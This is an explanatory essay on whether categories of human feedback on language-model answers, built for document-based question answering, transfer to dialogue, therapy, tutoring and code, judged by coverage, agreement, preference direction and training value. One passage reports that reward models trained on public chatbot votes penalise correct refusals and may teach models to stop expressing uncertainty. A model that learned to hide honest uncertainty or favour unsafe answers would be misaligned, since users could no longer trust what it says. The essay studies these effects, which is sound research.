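# Do Categories of Human Feedback Built for One Task Transfer to Others? Social Dialogue, Therapy, Tutoring and Code

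## What is a feedback taxonomy, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A feedback taxonomy is a fixed list of categories for sorting people's reasons for liking or disliking the output of a language model, an AI system that writes text in answer to a request. Typical categories are "factually wrong", "too wordy" and "ignores my instructions". Developers use these lists to find out what is going wrong with a model, and some use them to train it. People usually build a taxonomy from comments on one kind of task. It transfers if it still works on a different task, but "works" can mean at least four things, and a taxonomy can work in one sense but not another.

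### What a category adds to a thumbs-down

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines human feedback as a function that takes an input x and one or more outputs y₁ to yₙ and returns some feedback f. The variety is mostly in f, which can be a score, a ranking, a marked error, a corrected version or a comment in plain words. In one example, a system translates a Portuguese sentence praising the country's food as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A rater could give that translation a low score, or a professional translator could mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error.

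Training mostly relies on a simpler kind of feedback than either. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will pick, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Or they can skip the reward model and shift the language model's probabilities directly towards the preferred answers, as direct preference optimization does. In both cases, each pair contributes one bit of information, and the person's reason for the choice is lost.

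An invented example shows how much that leaves out. Someone asks a model, which has a museum's web page to work from, whether the museum opens on Mondays. The model replies that the museum dates from 1911, has three floors and opens every day from ten to six. The page gives Monday as the closing day. A thumbs-down records that the answer was bad. If the user also marks the words "opens every day", the developer knows where the trouble is. Those words are a span, a continuous stretch of text that a person marks and comments on. (The general word for whatever a comment attaches to is its anchor, which could also be a turn in a conversation, a line of code or a whole session.)

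The category gives the reason for the thumbs-down. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of categories in which the opening hours would count as misrepresenting the source, and the remark about three floors would count as adding nothing useful. The first fault calls for more careful reading and the second for a shorter answer. With only the thumbs-down, a developer could easily fix the wrong fault. A free-text comment ("it's shut on Mondays, I nearly went") has more detail than any category, but such comments have to be sorted before anyone can count them.

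Sorting feedback by reason is useful when there is a lot of it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI reviewer of research papers that was put online and received 407 likes and 283 dislikes on its individual comments. When the dislikes were sorted by likely reason, 71% were attributed to false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. This breakdown is far more useful than the total, although a language model inferred the reasons and the users never stated them.

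Feedback categories are also used in rubrics and critic models. A rubric is a set of written criteria for scoring an output or a conversation, and a category can become one of those criteria. Developers train a critic model to find, label or score faults in another model's output, and a critic that labels faults can use the categories as its labels.

### The conjecture

CH-Wang and colleagues made their list for one setting, in which a model answers a question from a document found by search. The list has 20 reasons for liking a span of text and 19 for disliking one, plus "Other" on each side. In the limitations section of their December 2025 paper, they write that feedback on social dialogue, advice, therapy, tutoring or code generation "would presumably look quite different", and that those settings would need new taxonomies. They also question whether feedback on code should attach to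 spans of text at all.

This is a conjecture. They collected no comments on any of those tasks and did not try their list on them.

The conjecture could be right about some of the 19 reasons for disliking a span and wrong about others. Three of the reasons involve a source document: crediting the wrong source, misrepresenting the right one, and merely copying the source. A conversation about someone's divorce has no source document, so those three would probably go unused. But the other sixteen include "too wordy", "repeats itself" and "misunderstood my question", which could apply to almost any task.

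Other researchers have been similarly cautious about their own categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users push back, warns that its scheme may need "extension and revalidation" before it transfers, because cultures differ in how much deference people expect. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which describes a trial of AI reviewing at the AAAI-26 conference, offers a more concrete hint. The organisers used a language model to group survey responses about the trial into 33 themes, then reviewed the themes by hand and judged 24 of them specific to that trial, leaving nine that might apply elsewhere.

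Taxonomies that sort feedback by its form transfer easily between tasks. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, uses such a scheme (rankings, ratings, edits, comments) and states that it applies to any domain without modification. That is believable, but it is also nearly true by definition, since a complaint about a therapist's tone and a complaint about a broken function are both comments. A taxonomy of reasons depends on stronger assumptions about what people will say, so it can fail in more ways.

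### Four tests

Coverage is the easiest to measure. Annotators sort a sample of comments from the new task, and each comment either fits a named category or goes into "Other":

coverage = 1 − (comments under "Other" ÷ all comments)

Any measure of how many comments a taxonomy covers should come with the share of named categories that nobody used, because a taxonomy can cover every comment while half of its categories go unused.

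*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an example of good coverage on the task a taxonomy was built for. People noted errors in discussions between AI agents, and the study then checked those errors against its own taxonomy. A detailed label fitted 93.4% of them, and a broader parent category fitted 98.1% of the same errors. Coverage rises as categories get vaguer, so a taxonomy can easily pass this test by being vague. The list for document-based answers includes "I just disagree with it" and "It feels generic or incomplete", and either could fit many complaints from any task.

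Agreement asks whether two people put the same comment in the same category. Raw agreement flatters a lopsided list: if 80% of comments are about wordiness, two annotators who hand out labels blindly in that proportion will still match on at least 64% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 items into six failure types and chose the same type for 213 of them. That is 71% agreement, but kappa was 0.588, which implies that they would have agreed on about 30% of the items by chance.

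There is no settled threshold for acceptable agreement between annotators. That study calls 0.588 moderate, while the study of user pushback describes an average of 0.58 as moderate to substantial. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.88 among expert annotators using fourteen categories of failure in teams of AI agents. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) derives failure categories automatically from the logs of AI agents and accepts a taxonomy only once kappa reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Its annotators are language models, so the kappa threshold may not suit human annotators.

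Agreement is harder to interpret when annotators mark spans, because they can differ over where a fault begins and ends as well as over what it is. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) found that agreement on the same task looked different under a measure that rewards sufficient overlap than under a stricter kappa computed word-piece by word-piece. Agreement was steadier for formatting faults, which have explicit cues, than for faults of argument. CH-Wang and colleagues report negligible agreement on exact spans and reasons even on their source task. They attribute this to annotators leaving out points they would have endorsed if asked, which is plausible, but they did not check by asking them. Either way, a low kappa on a new task counts against transfer only if kappa was higher on the old one.

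Direction is about whether a category still marks a fault, or still marks a merit. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, offer a way to measure it from preference pairs. Let z be how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ the difference in their lengths. Then fit

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are weights estimated from the data. If β is positive, people in that setting treat the feature as a merit, and if it is negative, as a fault. A category keeps its direction when β has the same sign on both tasks.

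A preference found in one dataset often does not hold in another. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given feature, on 10,000 examples per dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where the public votes between chatbots, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, whereas in HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14. A preference can also fade without reversing. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three datasets reward politeness and found values of 0.14 and 0.15 for two of them, and 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, for general votes from a chatbot arena.

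These datasets differ in who voted as well as in what the conversations were about, so the reversals can't all be attributed to the task. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, so their results don't directly apply to code. The results do show that a category can change sign between datasets even when its name and definition stay the same.

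Training value is the test that matters most to a developer who plans to train on the categories:

training value = quality after training with the categories − quality after training on the same comments without them

The phrase "the same comments" is essential. CH-Wang and colleagues found that training on marked spans with reasons beat training on plain comparisons, but they didn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the spans. They list as an open question what would happen if annotators skipped the reasons and the model had to guess what was wrong with each span. So we don't know whether these categories improve training even on the task they came from.

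There is some reason to expect richer feedback to add only modestly to what choices between answers reveal about people's overall preference. The survey of complex feedback analysed a dataset that holds choices, scores and written comments on the same answers, and found that the choices carried most of the information needed to recover that preference. The comments were more useful for explaining how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed.

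The closest thing to a direct comparison, in the 2026 paper by Cemri and colleagues, involves neither human comments nor training. They had a software-repair agent stop and check its own work, varying only what it checked against. In a single run on 50 tasks, the agent solved 60% with free-text reflection, 68% with the general list of fourteen failures, and 70% with a list derived from its own past runs. The general list therefore added four solved tasks, and the tailored list added one more. They also tried lists from the wrong domain. When an automated search used the list to redesign an agent, a mismatched list lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.5 points on a set of 40 questions. When the list only helped to choose among finished attempts, a mismatched one made little difference and occasionally did better, because the selection procedure could learn to ignore unhelpful categories. Whether a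 taxonomy from another domain does harm seems to depend on how heavily the procedure relies on it.

### One taxonomy, different verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a team applies a taxonomy of 19 categories to 200 comments from a new task. Annotators put 70 of the comments under "Other" and never use 5 of the 19 categories. Two annotators agree on 70% of the comments, compared with the 40% expected by chance.

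Coverage is 1 − 70/200, or 65%. The unused share is 5/19, about 26%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.50. The taxonomy misses both thresholds, 0.70 and 0.75, though not by a hopeless margin. If "Other" counted as a label, some of the agreement is just both annotators finding that no category fits. The team should compute kappa again using only the comments that both annotators gave a named category. These figures don't measure direction or training value, because the team has not yet asked which answers people prefer or trained anything.

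A taxonomy can pass one test and fail another because each test examines a different link between a comment and a better model. A taxonomy of "good" and "bad" would cover every comment and probably have a good kappa, but it would add no information to a thumbs-down. Annotators might agree perfectly on which replies contain a joke, yet their labels could still train a model in the wrong direction if it were rewarded for jokes because Reddit users like them, when its own users don't. Cemri and colleagues similarly note that meeting their own threshold shows that annotators can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories are correct. Conversely, a short list that catches only a tenth of the comments could have high training value if that tenth contained the dangerous mistakes.

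The repairs also differ, which matters for the claim that other settings would need new taxonomies. Low coverage calls for new categories, or for a new list if it is low enough. Poor agreement may need only sharper definitions. If a category's direction is reversed, a team can keep the category and flip its sign, but it will miss the reversal if it looks only at coverage and kappa. If the categories add nothing in training, a developer can leave them out and still use them to diagnose faults.

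## How are the categories built for one task?

CH-Wang and colleagues based their list on three people's written comments on a hundred answers. The task limited what those people could complain about, and it also shaped the categories through the design of the annotation screen and the wording of the checkboxes. Other researchers have started from crowd workers, experts, theories or older lists, and the source task shapes their categories at similar points.

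### From documents to checkboxes

The team collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers from the online archive arXiv. For each document, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote five questions that could have led a search system to it. The prompt required "highly creative" questions that could not be answered in a few words. One question, based on a customer's review, was a request for a staff training programme that balances "sass" with professionalism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, then wrote two answers to each question, with the document in its prompt.

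There was no earlier conversation, so nobody could object that an answer ignored something said before. But every answer had a source it could misrepresent, and long answers to open-ended questions are easy to pad.

In a pilot, three annotators read 100 answers to 50 questions, highlighted the spans they liked or disliked, and wrote a phrase or sentence about each. The team turned these comments into categories by thematic analysis, a method from psychology for finding repeated patterns of meaning in text. They followed the six phases in *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006).

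The analyst first reads all the material, then codes it by attaching a short label to each interesting feature of each comment. Suppose three pilot comments read "said this already", "could have been one line" and "the reviewer never claimed that". Their codes might be "repetition", "length" and "source misread". In the third phase, the analyst sorts codes into candidate themes, so "repetition" and "length" might both go under "padding". Codes that fit nowhere can go in a temporary "miscellaneous" theme. The analyst then checks the candidate themes against the comments and the whole dataset, merging themes that overlap, splitting those that are too broad and dropping those with too little supporting data. In the last two phases, the analyst defines and names the themes, then writes the report.

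The figure of 19 reasons for disliking a span is partly a judgement about how finely to divide complaints. The list separates "It repeats itself unnecessarily" from "It's too wordy", but another analyst could have merged them without breaking any rule. Braun and Clarke have no formula for the right number of themes. They advise stopping when further refinement adds nothing substantial, and they don't think a theme has to be frequent to be important. Clarke's study of 26 talk shows identified six key themes, which appeared in as few as 2 and as many as 22 shows. CH-Wang and colleagues don't report which themes they merged or dropped to reach 19.

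Of the 19 reasons for disliking a span, five concern poor content, two concern misleading sourcing and five concern craft and style. The remaining seven are "other issues", such as ignoring instructions or giving only one side. The 20 reasons for liking a span form a separate list, matching the two highlighting modes on the annotators' screen. Each checkbox therefore marks either a merit or a fault. An annotator can record that a span is "engaging—maybe even a little funny" only as a merit. Someone who finds the joke out of place has to choose the more general "The tone or style doesn't fit what I expect".

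### What the annotators did with the list

Four new annotators then used the checkboxes. They had to imagine that they had asked the question, highlight what they liked and disliked in two answers, tick every reason that applied to each span, and choose the better answer. The dataset covers 277 answers, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones.

Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 words per span, and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each span. The categories therefore mostly describe long passages that went wrong in several ways at once.

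Annotating a pair of answers took 455 seconds on average, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better one. Thirty-six seconds is little time for about ten highlights and forty ticks, so the marking presumably replaced some of the time annotators would otherwise have spent deciding. The team's similar explanation is that people who compare two long answers carefully already have reasons in mind, so writing them down adds little time.

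All four annotators worked on the same 100 items so that the team could measure agreement. Their kappa for which answer was better was 0.47, which the team calls moderate. They barely agreed on exact spans and reasons, which the team attributes to omission.

Results from Scarecrow, an older scheme for marking errors in machine-written news text, partly support that explanation. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had ten crowd workers mark each paragraph and compared each worker with the other nine. Of the text a worker marked as redundant, 88% was also marked redundant by at least one other worker, but the worker found only 35% of what the others marked. Omission would produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't hold for every category, since the others backed up only 17% of what a worker marked as common-sense errors.

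CH-Wang and colleagues go further and treat variation between annotators as information about the breadth of human preferences rather than as noise. Evidence from translation makes that doubtful. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked annotators experienced with MQM, a standard list of translation errors, to mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29% of errors overlapped between an annotator's two passes, and only 19% when the category also had to match. If annotators disagree with themselves this much, the variation between them can't all reflect preference. Some of the variation in the newer dataset is probably noise too, but we can't tell how much without repeat annotations.

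Poor agreement on spans is also normal for this kind of work. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured agreement with F1, a score that penalises both missed and unmatched marks and equals 1 when two sets match perfectly. Human annotators reached 0.51 when an overlap of a single character counted as a match. When both people also had to give the span the same label, the score fell to 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.07 for "inappropriate for context" and zero for register, the level of formality. Register errors were fairly rare, which also lowers the score. Still, a taxonomy for therapy or social dialogue would have to rely heavily on judgements of tone and context, which translation annotators struggled to agree on.

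### From a disliked span to a preference pair

The reasons affect training at only one point, when Llama rewrites its own answer. The prompt contains the original answer, the source document and everything the annotator marked, with the ticked reasons written out as sentences ("I dislike this because..."). Llama must fix exactly one disliked span per step, working from left to right, and print the whole answer each time. An automatic check measures how much the text has changed and rejects sequences that break this rule, and Llama tries again.

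Suppose an annotator marks two spans in the answer about the museum, "has three floors" because it adds nothing useful and "opens every day" because it misrepresents the source. The rewriter removes the first span from the original answer, a⁰, to produce a¹, then corrects the second to produce a². This gives two preference pairs, with a¹ preferred to a⁰ and a² preferred to a¹. Each of the 1,303 disliked spans produced one such pair. The rewriter uses the category as an instruction, but the training data contain only the better and worse texts.

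The team trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and had people compare the resulting models' answers. They summarised the outcomes as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then

Pr(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the top model | Elo, automatic judge |
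|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sampled down | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary comparisons and stepwise edits implies that the stepwise model would win about 73% of the time. The interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, because the human ratings rest on 263 judgements of answers to 40 prompts. A GPT-4 evaluator made 2,898 comparisons, which gave a larger gap of 253 points and a much narrower interval, so the advantage over ordinary comparisons is probably real. Neither the human ratings nor the GPT-4 comparisons showed a reliable difference between full rewrites and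 stepwise edits. Using all 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 also made little difference.

The team never had Llama rewrite the same spans without the reasons, so the 169 points are the joint effect of spans, reasons and rewriting, and the categories could account for most of them or almost none. The team also leaves rewriting without any human feedback for future work. Llama might well detect without the checkbox that a marked sentence repeats the one before, in which case the checkbox adds nothing. It would have more trouble detecting that a reader found the tone wrong.

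Kocmi and colleagues ran something close to the missing comparison, though they were evaluating translations, not training a model. Their annotators marked error spans and graded each error as major or minor without assigning it a category, then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. This took about 34 seconds per paragraph, against 49 with the full MQM list, or 32% less time. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the time saved mainly to dropping the categories. Each method's ranking of translation systems agreed with an independent, high-quality MQM annotation on 94.9% of pairs of systems.

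The categories therefore seem to have been unnecessary for ranking. However, the test covered only English to German, and the overall score contributed to the result, since rankings based on the spans alone were less accurate. Ranking also requires less information than rewriting, because a rewriter has to know what to change and not only how bad the errors are. Kocmi and colleagues accept that their protocol doesn't break errors down by type, because they designed it for evaluation and not for diagnosis.

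### Crowd workers, experts, theories and older lists

Dou and colleagues started Scarecrow's list of categories from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen in machine-written text. They then refined the list over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. They wanted categories that ordinary readers could apply after an hour or two of training, and ended up with ten. Models no newer than GPT-3 wrote the paragraphs by continuing a news article's opening sentence, so the error rates are now only of historical interest, but the list is still a useful comparison.

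Comparing Scarecrow with the list for document-based answers shows how much the categories depend on the sample of outputs. Scarecrow has three categories of factual error (bad maths, encyclopaedic errors and violations of common sense), where the newer list has a single "factually wrong". Scarecrow has no category for sourcing, because the paragraphs had no source to cite, or for misunderstood questions, because the paragraphs weren't answering any. Its nearest equivalent to a misunderstood question is "Off-Prompt", for text that strays from the opening sentence or contradicts it. Dou and colleagues kept grammar as one broad category because large models were already making fewer grammatical mistakes. They also limited the text to a paragraph, partly because longer passages would have introduced errors of narrative structure.

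Two more of Scarecrow's ten categories, "Technical Jargon" and "Needs Google", depend on the reader. They mark places where a layperson would need outside help, and an engineer reading the same paragraph about a solar plant might mark nothing. Annotators applied more of these two labels to human-written news than to any model's text, so the labels partly measure the gap between what a text assumes and what its readers know.

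Some categories are based on experts' judgments. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), researchers recruited eight people with graduate training in creative writing to edit 200 model-written paragraphs, most of them fiction. The writers made about 1,600 edits and described the problems in their own words, using 50 different labels. The researchers condensed these labels into a taxonomy, which 18 professional writers then applied in 8,035 further edits. Similar work with supervisors produced a taxonomy for counselling. Expertise gives these taxonomies authority in their own fields, but they reflect what professionals care about, which may differ from what the model's users would complain about.

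Experts also have to agree on what the words mean. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes a list of categories that began with a survey of experts. Five professional copy-editors tried the list on news articles and document-based answers, then met to discuss the results. They disagreed mostly about terminology and labelling strategy, and less often about which text to mark. Their discussion led to the final categories. Such a meeting probably improves agreement among attendees, but annotators on a new task will have only the written definitions.

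The categories depend as much on what people can mark as on who they are. Scarecrow's workers had to choose the smallest span that contained a problem and give it exactly one label, whereas the annotators of document-based answers could highlight a long passage and tick every reason that applied. The creative writers had to suggest a rewrite for each span they highlighted, which works for a cliché but leaves no obvious place for the complaint that a story should have started somewhere else. Omissions are hard to record in any scheme based on spans, because there is no text to highlight. Kocmi and colleagues had to add a special tag for words that a translation leaves out. In tutoring or therapy, the most important criticism might be that the model never asked a question, and categories built from comments on spans would tend to under-represent that criticism.

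Some researchers begin with a theory instead. The categories in the FELT framework, for instance, come from research on teaching. Braun and Clarke call this kind of coding "theoretical", and they expect it to describe one aspect of the data in more detail but the data as a whole less fully. A theory-based list depends less on any one sample of outputs. But the theory also comes from a particular task, so a category based on classroom research can fail to match anything that people say about a chatbot.

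Researchers can also cut down an older list, as they did to produce a five-category taxonomy of feedback in chat. Dou and colleagues similarly advise later users of Scarecrow to merge labels according to what they observe and to use coarser categories where necessary. Merging usually raises coverage and agreement on the task at hand, but it can remove distinctions that matter for another task. For example, a team working on news text could sensibly merge bad maths into a general category of factual error because the label was rare there, but they would need the separate label if they later applied the list to a maths tutor.

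In *AutoLibra*, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) replaced the analyst's judgement about merging categories with a measurement. They collected comments on whole runs of AI agents, one comment per run, and used language models for the steps of thematic analysis. One model split each comment into separate points and linked each point to something the agent had done, and another grouped similar points into categories. Praise and criticism of the same behaviour, such as "responds quickly" and "froze at the end", went into a single category. The team generated sets of 4 to 13 categories and scored each set on coverage and on redundancy, the share of an automatic judge's findings that no person had mentioned. They kept the least redundant set among those with nearly the highest coverage. Coverage usually levelled off at between six and ten categories.

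The best coverage was 88% on two web-browsing tasks but 60% on Sotopia, a simulation in which agents act out social situations. Zhu and colleagues think the variety of situations in Sotopia is the likely cause. Their measure of coverage is also stricter than the share of comments that fit a category, because the automatic judge's verdict has to match the commenter's. People who checked 40 of the judge's ratings per task found 85% fully correct on Sotopia, against 95% and 100% on the two web tasks, so the judge's errors could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The 60% came from categories built on comments about those same social interactions, so it is a fairer benchmark than 100% for any categories brought in from another task.

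## Why might categories that work on one task fail on another?

A taxonomy can fail on a new task in at least five ways. It may lack a category that people need, or include one that never applies. The same words may mean something else on the new task, or what was a merit on the old task may be a fault on the new one. Annotators may also be unable to label some faults, because they can't see them or because the fault isn't in any single span. There is good data only on merits becoming faults, and it comes from general chat, not from therapy, tutoring or code.

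### Five ways to fail

Suppose a user mentions that she is vegetarian, and six messages later the model suggests a chicken recipe. She complains that it forgot. The list that CH-Wang and colleagues made for document-based answers has no category for forgetting, since every question in their source task started a new conversation. If the annotator files the complaint under "Other", coverage falls and the gap is easy to notice. But the annotator could instead tick "It ignores the instructions I gave", even though the user gave no instruction. Coverage then looks fine, and the developer works on instruction-following instead of memory.

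A category that never applies to the new task usually does less harm. When a child is practising fractions and the model cites nothing, "It credits the wrong source for a claim" is useless, but annotators can leave the box empty. It causes problems if they start using the category for something else. In a long chat, for example, they might tick "It misrepresents what the source actually says" when the model misquotes the user.

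The same words would then express a different complaint. "It's off-topic or irrelevant to my question" could shift in a similar way. In a document-based answer, it marks a passage to cut, but in small talk, where people change the subject all the time, it might mean that the model changed the subject just as the user was getting to something important. Kappa can't detect this shift, because two annotators on the new task may share the new meaning and agree perfectly. The shift causes problems later, when someone adds up the counts from both tasks or applies a critic model trained on the old meaning.

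The same category might count in a response's favor on one task and against it on another. "It directly answers my question" is a merit when someone asks for a museum's opening hours, but a tutor that gives a pupil the answer may spoil the exercise.

The remaining faults are hard to record with any list. Imagine a model that agrees with everything a user says about a quarrel with her sister, over forty messages. Each reply could be fine by itself, and the fault is the pattern. CH-Wang and colleagues did let annotators tick reasons for an answer as a whole as well as for spans, which helps with a fault spread across one answer but not with one spread across a conversation. (A program can likewise fail because of how its parts interact, with no faulty span.)

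Annotators can also miss a fault in a span. The guidelines told them to "briefly skim" the source document, so they could easily overlook a subtle misrepresentation even on the source task. They were also only imagining that they had asked the question. They would presumably miss more on a task that requires medical knowledge or knowledge of the user's life. Coverage doesn't measure these omissions, because it is a share of the comments that people make.

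### Sorting the 39 reasons

The table below uses the wording of the reasons on the published list to sort them by how they might apply to a new task. Nobody has tested this sorting on comments from other tasks, and another reader could reasonably move several entries.

| | Reasons for disliking a span | Reasons for liking a span |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a retrieved document | 3: credits the wrong source; misrepresents the source; just copies it | 2: draws on the retrieved document; the assistant generated it on its own |
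| Likely to transfer | 15: factually wrong; weak opinion or advice; adds nothing useful; off-topic; toxic; too many options; confusing; repetitive; too wordy; wrong tone; generic or incomplete; misunderstood me; ignored my instructions; too one-sided; lacks depth | 7: helps my general understanding; useful fact; sensible conclusion; important caveat; attention to the details of my query; well written; well organised |
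| Direction may reverse | 1: I just disagree with it | 11: directly answers my question; leads up to the answer; gives a recap; echoes my query; assesses how reliable the information is; suggests possibilities; defines a term; offers an opinion; corrects or clarifies my question; admits uncertainty; engaging or funny |

Reasons tied to a document are the clearest examples of categories that might fail on another task. "The assistant generated it on its own" is one of these reasons, because the distinction is only meaningful when the text could have come from a document instead.

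The reasons for disliking a span are much less likely to reverse between tasks than those in the other column, because most of them are worded as criticisms, such as "too wordy", "repeats itself unnecessarily" and "factually wrong". "Too wordy" is a criticism on any task, but the threshold for it can change. A length that suits a report may be far too much for a text message, and a critic model trained on reports would apply the wrong threshold.

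Most reasons for liking a span describe what the text does, which may help in one setting but not in another. Echoing the query can reassure someone reading a long answer that the model interpreted the query correctly, but it delays the reply in a quick exchange. Readers may welcome an opinion from a film critic but not from a reference librarian.

"I just disagree with it" is the only reason for disliking a reply that seems likely to indicate a good reply on another task. A user may dislike a reply because it contradicts a mistaken belief, and in some settings contradicting that belief is the model's job.

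Based on this sorting, the conjecture that other settings need new taxonomies seems stronger for likes than for dislikes. This matters less for the original training method, because the model rewrote only the disliked spans.

### What people's choices show about direction

The strongest evidence on direction comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for the features that predict which of two answers people choose. Their three-step method finds these features in the data instead of starting from a list of categories.

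The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct each difference using only about four of its 32 features, so each feature tends to capture a recognisable contrast, such as "uses emojis".

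In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast in a short phrase. To check the phrase, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these labels don't correlate significantly with its values.

The last step is the regression given earlier, which controls for length. Otherwise, "gives examples" could look popular only because answers with examples are longer. A feature's effect is the difference between an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and when it has less. Since the order of the answers is random, an effect of +7 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 53.5% of the time and its rival about 46.5%.

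Movva and colleagues separate measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for a feature, such as formality, is measurable if the paired answers differ on that feature, and expressed if the feature also predicts which answer people choose. If both answers in every pair were equally formal, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people like formality.

The categories that emerge from feedback can depend heavily on where the answers come from. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed more in content. Lists of complaints also depend on the model used. CH-Wang and colleagues could only collect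 complaints about mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B made, so a category may be missing from their list only because the model rarely made that mistake.

Many expressed preferences changed direction between datasets. On Reddit, informal language raised a comment's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and answering with a joke raised it by 3. Annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured both. The joke estimate is weak evidence by itself, because it is among the smaller ones and Movva and colleagues found significant effects for only 12 of Reddit's 25 features. The earlier comparison of flippant jokes is better evidence for the reversal.

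The sharpest conflict is over refusals. LMArena voters penalised them, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred them when a request was unethical. The refusals that LMArena voters rejected were often correct, and the winning answers often contained unsafe content.

This conflict carries over into training. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose correctly in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, and accuracy rose to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other tests. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, but the result supports keeping a reversed category and flipping its sign.

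The list for document-based answers includes admitting uncertainty as a merit. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering carried a 14-point penalty, and on LMArena cautious, noncommittal framing carried a 21-point penalty. These features mix honest doubt with evasion, so the penalties don't show that people dislike honest doubt. A model trained on the votes could easily fail to separate the two, and Movva and colleagues warn that it may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

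Even within PRISM, offering an opinion doesn't consistently raise or lower an answer's score. Answers lost 8 points for asserting definitive opinions, but 14 for declining to express any opinion on a controversial topic. Annotators seem to have wanted the model to engage without taking over, and a single "offers an opinion" checkbox can't record that preference.

Direct, on-topic answers, by contrast, won more often across the datasets, by as much as 36 points in Community Alignment. The sorting above lists "Directly answers my question" among the reasons that may reverse, and it may well reverse in tutoring, but these votes provide no evidence of that.

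A feature's name can mislead even when it is clear whether people like or dislike the feature. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, probably because the emphasis was off-topic. In one example, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A team that recorded the complaint as "dislikes sustainability" would apply the wrong lesson to questions where the environment matters.

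The direction of a preference also varies between people on the same task. Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Their model gives each annotator a separate coefficient for paragraphs, and these coefficients have an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. With that much spread, a different group of annotators could have a considerably different average, even on the same task.

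The method has two limits that matter for transfer. First, Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so we can learn little from their results about whether "factually wrong" transfers. Second, the features correlate with people's choices but are not the reasons people gave for them. When annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. This is good evidence that the features are connected to people's reasons, though many explanations had no match.

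### How much stays the same

*Feedback Forensics* gives a more encouraging picture. It covers 40 traits chosen in advance, with an AI judge deciding which answer in each pair shows more of a trait. The main measure is

strength = kappa × relevance

Kappa here measures how well the trait matches people's choices, from −1 (they always pick the answer with less of it) to 1 (they always pick the answer with more). Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. The datasets were LMArena, PRISM and MultiPref. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same answers.

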